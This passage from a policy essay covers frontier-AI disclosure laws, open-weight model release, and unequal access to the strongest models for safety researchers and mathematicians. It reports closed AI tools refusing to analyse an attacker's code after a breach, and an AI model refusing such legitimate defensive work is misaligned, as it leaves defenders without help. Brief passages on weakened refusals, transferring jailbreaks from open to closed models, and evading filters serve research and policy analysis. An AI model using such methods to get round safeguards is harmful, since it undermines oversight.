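| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Up to $3 million for later violations | Begins in 2027; also requires independent audits |

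All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they require two kinds of public document. The largest developers, which New York defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that explains which risks they would treat as catastrophic, how they would reduce them, how they protect model weights and how they decide on internal use. All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and a summary of risk assessments. They don't have to publish this report for a model they never release, so the public may learn a company's general rules for internal use but not which models it uses internally.

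The laws also concentrate on extreme events. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes New York's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A biased hiring tool falls far below that threshold. The required documents also leave out most of the subjects on which the index found no disclosure. The EU now requires a summary of training data, but companies can still withhold information from the public about computing power, patterns of use and effects on society. The lack of information about computing power is a problem for the American laws in particular, because outsiders need that figure to tell which models the laws cover, and New York has not named any covered models.

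New York is still building the office that will receive the reports. It made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Companies have been able to register since 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

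Congress may still override much of this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a narrower draft, which would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. In return, states could not create new duties on risk transparency, audits or the reporting of catastrophic incidents, according to a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA. Whether existing state laws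 survive would depend on how the final text treats duties that states have already imposed.

A Senate draft reported in September would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models and by overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had passed neither proposal by early December, so the state laws stand.

### Does disclosure become a formality?

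Companies can answer every question and still tell the reader very little. In the 2025 index, Anthropic's entries for 27 of the 100 indicators contain the same sentence about proprietary information. Answers have grown longer over the years, and nearly all of IBM's answers copy the format of the index team's sample answers. A law that requires a safety framework can have the same problem, since lawyers can write one that commits the company to nothing specific.

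Defenders of disclosure reply that precise questions are harder to evade. The index's team tightened several of its questions in 2025 because the old wording had given companies points for useless answers. Readers can compare uniform answers, even if they may be dull. Pressure has also led companies to publish new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each in 2024. By 2025, eight of the thirteen companies described how they protect their weights from theft, a subject on which most companies had previously published nothing.

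Even a dull document lets outsiders hold a company to what it has said. British lawmakers criticized Google for delaying its report on Gemini 2.5 because the company had promised to publish such reports. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Outsiders can detect such a retreat only if they have the earlier text. The state laws make it harder to retreat quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the change within 30 days.

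This reply is strongest for promises and simple quantities. It is weaker for risk assessments, because a company can fill many pages with accurate statements and still leave out a test that went badly.

### Can readers check what companies publish?

Outsiders mostly can't repeat the tests that AI companies run on their own models. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the index published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM did so for its tests of risk. None of the companies published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of safeguards, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. The index team can't check the results either, because it scores whether a company has answered and cannot inspect the company's records.

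An accurate figure can also mislead. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, based on the local electricity grids where the computers were located. It also reported a total of zero, on the basis that it matches its electricity use with renewable energy. Both figures follow recognised accounting methods, but readers cannot check the electricity use behind either.

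Publishing more would solve part of the problem. If companies released their code and prompts, anyone with ordinary access to a released model could rerun their tests and would at least notice a large discrepancy. Even unverified statements help outsiders decide what to test. Nine companies list the risks they considered, so a researcher can test for those risks or for ones missing from the list. Employees can often tell when a public statement is false, which is why California and Illinois protect those who report problems and require developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

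None of this helps with a model that outsiders cannot use, or with records of incidents. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the state will know about incidents that its residents do not. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a secure channel through which states could share their confidential reports, but that would inform more officials, not the public. Confidentiality is reasonable for detailed accounts of a theft or an attack, which could help the next attacker. Withholding the number and general type of incidents is harder to justify.

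The state laws also leave out many near misses. Bot Mutiny notes that New York's definition counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone seems to fall outside that part of the definition, although the public and other developers would want to hear about it early. The June federal draft dropped the requirement of actual harm.

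The fullest reply is an independent audit, which Illinois will require. Under the June draft, a licensed auditor would examine each of the largest developers every six months, with access to unredacted documents, and would have to report what it examined, its methods and their limits. The Future of Privacy Forum describes such verification as a middle way between trusting companies to assess themselves and having the government do it. The public would still not see the evidence and would have to trust the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the auditor is free to report bad findings, and under the draft each developer would choose and hire its own auditor.

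## The case for releasing weights and training data

Advocates of open release want everyone to be able to download a model's weights. People with their own copy can examine and test the model without needing an account that the developer might close or taking an auditor's word for the result. They can repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same version, adapt the model to new work and keep it for as long as they like. Advocates also object to a few companies deciding who may use a technology that many others will depend on.

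### A model that no company can withdraw

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule on a shared online service, so it switched both models off for everyone, and anyone partway through a study of Fable 5 had to stop. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic began restoring access around the start of July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

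A downloaded copy of a model keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its prices or receives an order from a government. Its weights also stay the same, so a second team can test exactly what the first team tested.

But having a copy of a model guarantees access only to that model. The developer may withhold the weights of its next one, as Mistral did with the flagship that the 2025 transparency index scored. And although no government can delete every copy, it can ban their use, and universities would comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

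### What researchers can do with weights, and what they need data for

Researchers who have only the weights can study and retrain the finished model, but they can't see how training shaped it. That requires a fully open model, whose developer also publishes the training data and code, and preferably checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

| Question | What a researcher needs |
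|---|---|
| How much retraining does it take to remove the refusals? | Weights |
| Does the network represent a false statement differently from a true one? | Weights |
| Did the model copy this passage from a book? | Training data |
| Which examples taught the model this bad habit? | Weights, training data and code |
| At what point in training did an ability appear? | Checkpoints, and a record of what the model saw when |

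Few developers release both their weights and their training data. The best-known American one that does is Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and Ai2 published the datasets for each stage of training along with the code and logs. It has since concentrated on tools for other researchers. In October 2026 it released software for training much larger models, and on 30 November it released Olmicro, five small models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The models share one design and one training recipe, so researchers can compare sizes fairly. Researchers can also restart training from any saved checkpoint with a different recipe. Ai2 built the suite because researchers often get only the final weights, and because language models have changed a great deal since Pythia,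 a similar suite released in 2023.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used Ai2's material to investigate why a model began to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. The model, an earlier Ai2 release called OLMo 2 7B, changed during a common final stage of training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one in each pair. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how the team identified the pairs responsible using a probe, a simple detector that reads the network's internal activity. When the team removed those pairs and trained the model again, the harmful behaviour fell significantly. Someone with only the weights could have found that the model complied with such requests, but could not have found the cause or tested a fix.

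In another study, Goodfire used only the answer pairs to predict, before training, which behaviours the training would strengthen or weaken. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned. If this result holds for other models, developers could correct a dataset before training instead of searching through 260,000 pairs after a model fails a test.

Fully open models also let researchers trace where a model's abilities come from. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech studied how a language model learns to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document shaped the model's answer to a given test question. The calculation requires access to those documents. Seo, a researcher who studies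 how models acquire knowledge, told Ai2 that Olmo was the only sufficiently good model whose makers released both the data and the intermediate checkpoints. These accounts come from Ai2 and Goodfire, which both benefit from successful uses of open models, so they are better evidence of what such research can do than of how often it succeeds.

Apertus, the other leading fully open model, comes from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. They released version 1.5, which added images and audio, on 24 July 2026 and plan to release version 2.0 in 2027. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel runs it locally to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. By September people had downloaded it more than four million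 times, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, although its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, partly because it wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model.

Full openness reduces a model's quality. A developer that publishes its training data will avoid material it has no clear right to use, which Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says affects performance. An engineer at a Swiss company that works with Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Its makers don't dispute the gap. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

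Money is the other constraint. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for open scientific AI, and the first machines came online in May 2026, as Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reported. The award is large for a nonprofit, but it has to pay for a whole research programme, and training a single frontier model can cost more. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left because he wanted to work on AI at the largest scale. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that the board has to weigh whether trying to keep pace is the best use of philanthropic money.

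### The open letter of July 2026

On the day Apertus 1.5 appeared, 25 companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had just come close to the best American models in performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Without mentioning China, the signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", help startups and researchers get computing power, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

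Advocates of open weights make three economic arguments. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every small task. Competition increases among model developers and among the firms that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one provider. The first and third arguments are hard to dispute, given what Ticino does with Apertus. The second needs qualifying, because open weights spread the use of AI more widely than the ability to create it. If the few companies that can afford to train a leading model stopped publishing weights, everyone else would have only the older models already released.

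The signatories concede the main safety objection, which is that developers can't control weights once they publish them and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse". They answer that closed models also carry risks, because they can be stolen or misused and can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If society relies on only a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure. They also argue that defenders need models of similar ability to the advanced AI that attackers already use, and that more of a model's weaknesses will be found if many people can examine it.

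Supporters of open release gained an example that July, when American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code after a breach at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions instead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the incident also counts against closed models because the models involved did not have open weights, and OpenAI was running them on an internal test of hacking ability. The case shows that refusals meant to stop attackers can also obstruct the people cleaning up after an attack, though a closed developer could fix that by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less.

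The signatories rely heavily on the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and, in their view, has shown that transparency can be safer than secrecy. The comparison is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and repair it, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a file of weights that way. Training data and code are closer to source code, and the letter doesn't ask any company to publish those. People who run open-source software also install fixes because the flaws endanger them, whereas someone who has removed a model's safeguards to misuse it has no reason to install a better version, and other people bear the harm.

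The letter also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The signatories describe it as a common way to improve and test models, and want the law to deal separately with unlawful extraction from closed models. The Apertus team used distillation in making 16 compact models for people with modest hardware. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this passage surprising in a letter about weights. The passage makes more sense given the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Advocates of open models fear that if the government treats distillation as theft, it will restrict open models whose developers never used it.

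### Who signed, and what they gain

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) sorts the first 25 signatories into chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds. All the model developers among them already published weights. Most of these companies sell something that becomes more valuable when good models are free. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Buyers who run downloaded models on their own machines need chips, and unlike Google and Amazon, they don't design their own alternatives to Nvidia's. Software firms save money if they can choose among cheap models.

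OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 on 3 August. The number is weak evidence of commitment, because the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model. OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their leading models closed. Two days before the letter came out, Axios reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

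The signatories could be right despite their self-interest. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers benefits from open weights whether or not Nvidia profits. But if someone misuses a model, most of the harm falls on people other than chipmakers and software firms, so these companies' confidence that openness makes AI safer deserves less weight than their account of what customers want.

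### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July to critics who accused the company of seeking a ban: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees with the letter about access, customer control and, in at least some uses, competition. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. That could happen whether or not the government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He also fears cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems (roughly, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend). He thinks open weights may be riskier in these cases, because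 developers can hardly monitor their use and can never take them back. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei wants mandatory testing instead. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, would be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, while weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. He also wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

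He rejects the letter's claims about safety. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories' example was cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. Each side could be right about its own example. But a model's weights aren't divided by subject, so a developer that publishes them to help network defenders also publishes whatever the model knows about viruses. Anthropic mentions research on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. Neither document includes measurements of whether attackers or defenders gain more.

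The same testing requirement might affect open and closed models differently. If testers find a danger in a closed model, the developer can still fall back on filters and monitoring. Anthropic relied on both for Fable 5, and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attempts to get around the safeguards. An open model has to be safe without these protections, even after strangers have retrained it. In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. Under such a rule, the government could allow a developer to offer a model as a service but block the release of its weights. For the most capable models, mandatory testing could therefore come close to the ban that Amodei says he is not advocating, although it would rest on evidence about each model.

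Supporters of open release suspect that the purpose of restrictions is to protect leading AI companies from competition. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Bill Gurley, an investor at the venture firm Benchmark, pointed out that open weights compete with Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. Moonshot is accused of building one such competitor, Kimi K3, partly from Anthropic's own product. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says that this was never his goal. His exemption for weaker models addresses the concern for startups and universities, but not for open developers near the frontier, who pose the main threat to Anthropic's sales.

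Critics also accuse Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government ordered the June suspension, the company argued that the order achieved little because other public models could do the same things. The Next Web observed that advocates of open weights say the same about a ban on Chinese models, because the capability would remain available and only people who obey the rules would lose it. It also suggested that Anthropic could distinguish between selling a model that it can monitor and withdraw, as it wanted to keep doing in June, and permanently giving out copies. This distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. If a comparable open model is already in circulation, withholding a second one does little to reduce access to the capability, whatever the reason for caution about the first.

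### Can open models stand in for closed ones?

Many researchers study open models because they can't examine the internals of GPT or Claude, and they hope that what they learn applies to those models too. How much of it applies depends on the kind of finding. Jailbreaks are the easiest to check, since a researcher can develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one through an ordinary account. Methods also transfer well. For example, any company that trains on pairs of answers could apply Goodfire's technique to its own data.

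Findings about causes are harder to transfer. Goodfire established that ordinary training can accidentally weaken a safeguard, and that particular examples caused this in a model with 7 billion parameters. This is a good reason to look for the same problem in other models, but it doesn't show whether the problem occurred in Claude, which learned from different data and is far more capable. Behavior that appears only in very capable models may not appear in Olmo. Studying Olmo also can't reveal how a company's filters behave or what its unreleased models can do.

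Researchers also have to choose between a more capable stand-in and one with published training data. Kimi K3 is much closer to the frontier than Olmo or Apertus, but outside researchers can't trace its behaviour to a source unless Moonshot publishes the training data. Olmo and Apertus come with their data but lack the abilities that worry people most. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, the two models may answer alike in some respects, but similar answers can come from different internal mechanisms.

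Testing how well an open model stands in for a closed one requires running the same study on both. Any customer can do this for questions about outputs, but only the closed model's developer, or someone it gives access, can do it for questions about internal mechanisms or training data. A company could repeat a published Olmo study on its own model and report whether the result held. This would take some staff time and would not require releasing any weights, although outsiders would still have to trust the report.

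## The case for giving outsiders the same models as insiders

Researchers also use AI models as tools, and an open substitute helps them only with tasks it can do. Someone who wants help with a proof or the code for an experiment wants the strongest model, which the staff of a few companies usually get first. AI safety researchers outside those companies fear that they will soon work too slowly to matter. Many scientists, especially mathematicians, fear that their fields will come to depend on tools that a few firms own. Both groups object to unequal access to the strongest models, but they want different remedies.

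### The safety researchers' argument

Cleo Nardo, whose 2026 essay describes the model access gap, wants outsiders to have models about as good as those AI companies' staff use. Much of the work on making AI safe will happen outside the companies, and if AI comes to do most research, what a group can contribute will depend more on the quality of its model than on the size of its staff. Nardo therefore thinks outside safety groups should make equal access one of their top priorities for the next six to twelve months. Giving a few organisations access is a far smaller demand than public release, and although Nardo deliberately lists many candidates, Nardo allows that three to five might account for most of the benefit.

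Nardo gives five causes of the gap, starting with the one expected to matter most. A company may never release a model, or may release it late. It may add safeguards that make the public version less useful. It may charge more than outsiders can pay, or limit how many requests they can send. It may also let only its staff tune a model for particular work.

Non-release looked like a pressing problem when Nardo wrote in late June 2026, because the US order against foreign users had just led Anthropic to switch off its strongest models. Nardo expected governments to keep making release harder, and thought the current generation of models might be the last that companies sell widely. One commenter doubted this because AI companies need growing revenue and better models bring it in. Nardo replied that revenue could keep growing as more businesses adopted existing models, that investors could see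 the secret models in private demonstrations, and that a government might provide funding. Another commenter suggested that companies might keep selling improved models while reserving the largest for themselves.

Companies have so far kept releasing new models, as the first commenter expected. But Anthropic's August report on its internal "Model 2", which outperformed anything it sold, fits the second commenter's milder prediction. Outsiders can get better models every few months without ever having access to the best one.

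### What a delay costs

Outsiders used to lose almost nothing by using an older model for a few weeks, because each new model was only slightly better than the last. Nardo argues that this will change if AI speeds up AI research, and illustrates the point with figures from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. The figures show how many times faster research on AI software goes with AI's help than without it.

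| Date in the forecast | With the newest model | With a model three months older | With a model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

In February 2029, a team inside a company would do 84 days of unaided work in one day. An outside team using a model three months older would do nine days' worth, so the insiders would work about nine times as fast. With a six-month lag, they would work about 25 times as fast. In June 2028, a three-month lag would have made insiders only 1.4 times as fast. The advantage is larger in 2029 because models improve much more in each three months.

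These figures depend on a very fast forecast, in which AI automates coding in June 2028, overtakes the best human experts by February 2029 and reaches superintelligence that May. If the same progress took ten years instead of eleven months, a three-month lag would remain a minor nuisance. Nardo put question marks beside the two lagged figures for 2028 and expects the table to overstate the gap, because many outsiders work on policy or concepts, where AI helps less than it does with software. The table explains well why a fixed delay could become serious, but it is weak evidence that one will.

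### Safeguards, prices and tuning

Nardo did not expect safeguards to hold outsiders back much, because Nardo had seen no safety researchers complain about refusals. Several commenters then did. One who works on AI control (ways of using a model safely even if it cannot be trusted) called cybersecurity filters a huge problem for that work. A strategy researcher reported that Fable 5 blocked requests fairly often over about five days of reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. But another researcher had used the model for about two million tokens (fragments of text) of work on the insides of neural networks without any trouble. Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable 5 without its filters on AI research. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that Nardo ranked safeguards too low as an obstacle, at least for people whose safety research resembles an attack.

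Nardo is more hopeful about cost, and argues that if companies sold their internal models to safety groups without a markup, philanthropists could probably cover bills even in the billions of dollars, particularly if those philanthropists had invested early in computing as a hedge against rising prices. That may be true for a few well-funded organisations, but it doesn't help doctoral students.

Tuning comes last on the list because a model tuned for a company's own programmers should also be good at an outsider's programming. One commenter pointed out that this holds for people who use models but not for those who study them. Researchers who investigate a model's behaviour need to retrain it, see its internal activity or write the beginning of its answer. The commenter considers access for study about as important as access for use. Nardo's essay is mostly about use, so a company could fully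 meet Nardo's main demand without letting outsiders examine the model they use.

It is also hard to tell what would persuade a company to agree. Nardo had expected the main obstacle to be security, which outside groups could have prepared for. Then Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners largely for the critical infrastructure they ran, and in June nationality became the obstacle. A commenter was more encouraging, arguing that companies will increasingly want systems that stay safe even if one of their own employees turns hostile, and that interfaces built for this would also make it easier to admit outsiders.

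### Mathematicians without the best tools

The clearest example so far of the gap between insiders and outsiders comes from mathematics. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in about six weeks. A month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050. Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude that mathematicians at universities could not buy.

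Mathematicians had begun to organise well before this. About 60 people from ten countries met at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. The group worries that universities and funders will start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. That would disadvantage researchers without access to the technology and those who refuse to use it because they object to the values of the companies behind it.

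Equal access would help only the first of these groups, which may be why the signatories don't ask companies to share their internal models. They want laboratories for automated mathematics that are financially and administratively independent of industry, public investment in computing, and tools that need less computing power. They also suggest that a mathematician might accept a slower result for the sake of the discipline's values, one of which is that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. Jim Portegies, who led the project, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that technology companies often keep key details private. Google DeepMind, for example, took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, its theorem-proving system, in a peer-reviewed journal.

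An independent laboratory would let mathematicians choose their own problems and publish their methods, but they could not match Alpöge unless the laboratory also had a model of similar strength. The signatories seem willing to fall behind. Many of them have permanent posts, though, and falling behind does more harm to mathematicians who are still looking for one.

### What early-career mathematicians reported

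In October 2026 three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 doctoral students and postdocs at nearly 60 universities. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected academic posts to become harder to get.

DeepTech reports that more than half of respondents who used AI in their research disliked it, but over 60% bought subscriptions with their own money. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT plan. DeepTech attributes this spending mainly to fear of losing the race to publish. Nearly 70% also worried that money for basic research was moving to private AI laboratories.

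The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread beyond it, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. It is still good evidence that some young researchers feel obliged to pay for tools their universities do not provide, an expense that free access would remove.

Giving outsiders the same models as insiders would not remove the race to finish results first, and might make it worse. One respondent described a research group that shared a problem it had worked on for months with a visitor, and agreed with the visitor to solve it without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed a complete AI-generated proof. Several respondents said they now avoid discussing unfinished work. When everyone has a strong model, nobody loses to a better-equipped rival, but anyone who hears an idea can finish it first. Another respondent compared the $40,000 a year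 that a university might spend on a postdoc with $2,000 of AI for a professor. Giving professors free AI would make the postdoc look even more expensive.

### OpenAI's free places for academics

To address the problem of cost, OpenAI promised on 29 July 2026 to give 100,000 academics free access to its leading public models through 2027, with 10,000 places that summer. A successful applicant could bring four colleagues. By 10 August more than 13,000 people had applied on behalf of up to 65,000 researchers, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). That was up to 6.5 researchers for every summer place, and OpenAI held a lottery.

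By mid-November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, and OpenAI doubled its target to 200,000. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI announced 50,000 new grants, each for one researcher and up to two collaborators. The company dropped the lottery after complaints and now takes eligible applicants in the order they apply, which favours people who hear about the offer early. It also switched new grants from ChatGPT Pro, the $200 plan, to the cheaper Plus. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), OpenAI said that most participants' use would have fitted within the Plus limits, so the change lets it reach more teams.

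OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* currently restricts applications to faculty and postdocs who have published in the past three years. Doctoral students, who were part of the MIT survey, cannot apply on their own, and neither can the independent nonprofits that do much of the outside work on AI safety. The listed fields range from biology to physics but include no social science, so a psychologist studying how chatbots affect lonely people would not qualify.

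The programme gives all participants use access, so they can ask ChatGPT to review papers or test an idea, and have Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write and run their analysis. They cannot see the model's internal activity, query a version without safeguards or rely on one version staying available. A chemist may never need any of this, but someone investigating why ChatGPT gives worse advice to some users than to others does. For work that needs an API, OpenAI has a separate Researcher Access Program, which R&D World describes as a source of credits for qualifying projects. OpenAI also sells the models in the academic programme, so the programme does not narrow the gap in access between its staff and everyone else.

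OpenAI's terms let it analyse how participating scientists use ChatGPT and publish the results in aggregate, though by default it does not train models on their data. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 participants and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Participants also estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so this estimate shows how useful participants felt the tool was, not how much time it saved.

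### Depending on a supplier

A free subscription can leave a laboratory dependent on the company that gave it. The November grants last up to twelve months, and within four months of starting the program, OpenAI had already reduced what new recipients get. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, linked the original offer to savings in the cost of running OpenAI's agents, which the company explained the same week. If costs rise, or paying customers need the same chips, OpenAI will have less reason to renew the grants. By then a research team may have built its methods around Codex, and would have to pay for access or rebuild them.

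Scientists have always bought instruments from companies, and they can limit this risk by keeping their data and code in a form that works with a rival's model. But an AI model, unlike a microscope, can suggest what to study. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Mathematicians at Leiden had feared something similar, that research questions would gain priority because AI can handle them and not because experts think they matter. AI companies also compete for discoveries. OpenAI announced a solution in May 2026 to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, and Anthropic has the Riemann hypothesis.

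OpenAI says its strategy is to let researchers choose their own questions, and the study contains no evidence that ChatGPT steers them towards topics that suit the company. Outsiders would need study access to check whether it does, because they would have to send the same requests to a fixed version many times and compare its suggestions with those of other models.

Some money now goes to the research communities that have to deal with AI-produced results. In October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, began a $15 million scheme with OpenAI and Anthropic to fund workshops, common standards and checks on AI-produced mathematics, and to give researchers access to models and computing. Critics quoted by DeepTech said the money would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs and that the scheme mostly helps mathematicians digest what the companies produce.

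### Public computing

Publicly owned computing would reduce this dependence. In January 2023, the US task force that designed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year shared across all fields of science, roughly what a company may spend on training a single leading model. The NAIRR pilot widened access, but researchers still depended on suppliers because it relied partly on donations from AI companies.

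California's SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The law did not fund its construction. It made even the planning depend on a later appropriation and set 1 January 2027 as the deadline for a report on the design. European plans are larger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, though these are meant for companies as well as scientists.

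Swiss universities trained Apertus on a public supercomputer. No foreign government can switch the model off, but it is well behind the frontier. Public computing is therefore a good way to reduce dependence on other countries, but it does little to close the model access gap unless governments spend as much as the largest companies.

Governments can also arrange for their scientists to use the companies' models. Under the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, OpenAI is providing about 2,000 researchers with $4 million of access to Codex, or about $2,000 each. This gets them a stronger tool much sooner than a public model would, but leaves them dependent on the company. A government negotiating for thousands of people could at least insist on terms that no single laboratory can get, such as keeping a model version available for the length of a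 research grant.

### Ordinary users and poorer countries

Nardo's argument gives little support for ordinary users' access. It justifies access by what the recipients would do to make AI safer, so it is compatible with giving the best models to a few safety groups but not to the public. One commenter welcomed the prospect of less public access as a step towards pausing AI development, as long as safety groups kept theirs.

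The public's claim to access rests on fairness. OpenAI justified its academic programme by saying that frontier AI should benefit more than a handful of firms and wealthy laboratories. That reason applies to a rural clinic or a small business as much as to a university, but the programme leaves out many people to whom it applies. In July, OpenAI limited the programme to universities with a high level of research activity, and it still accepts applicants only from countries the company supports. For those who have to pay, the top plan costs $2,400 a year, more than the average annual income in the world's poorest countries.

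Poorer countries also have little say when access ends, as the June order against foreign users showed. Open weights protect them better against a cut-off, but they still need computers to run the models. Without public computing, a free model would mainly help countries that can already afford the hardware.

Most of these users do not need the newest model on the day a company's staff get it. A three-month delay might leave a safety group far behind when progress is very fast, but it matters little to someone who wants a contract explained or a diagnosis translated. Being shut out for years by price, language or nationality would hurt that person much more.

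## The case for graded access

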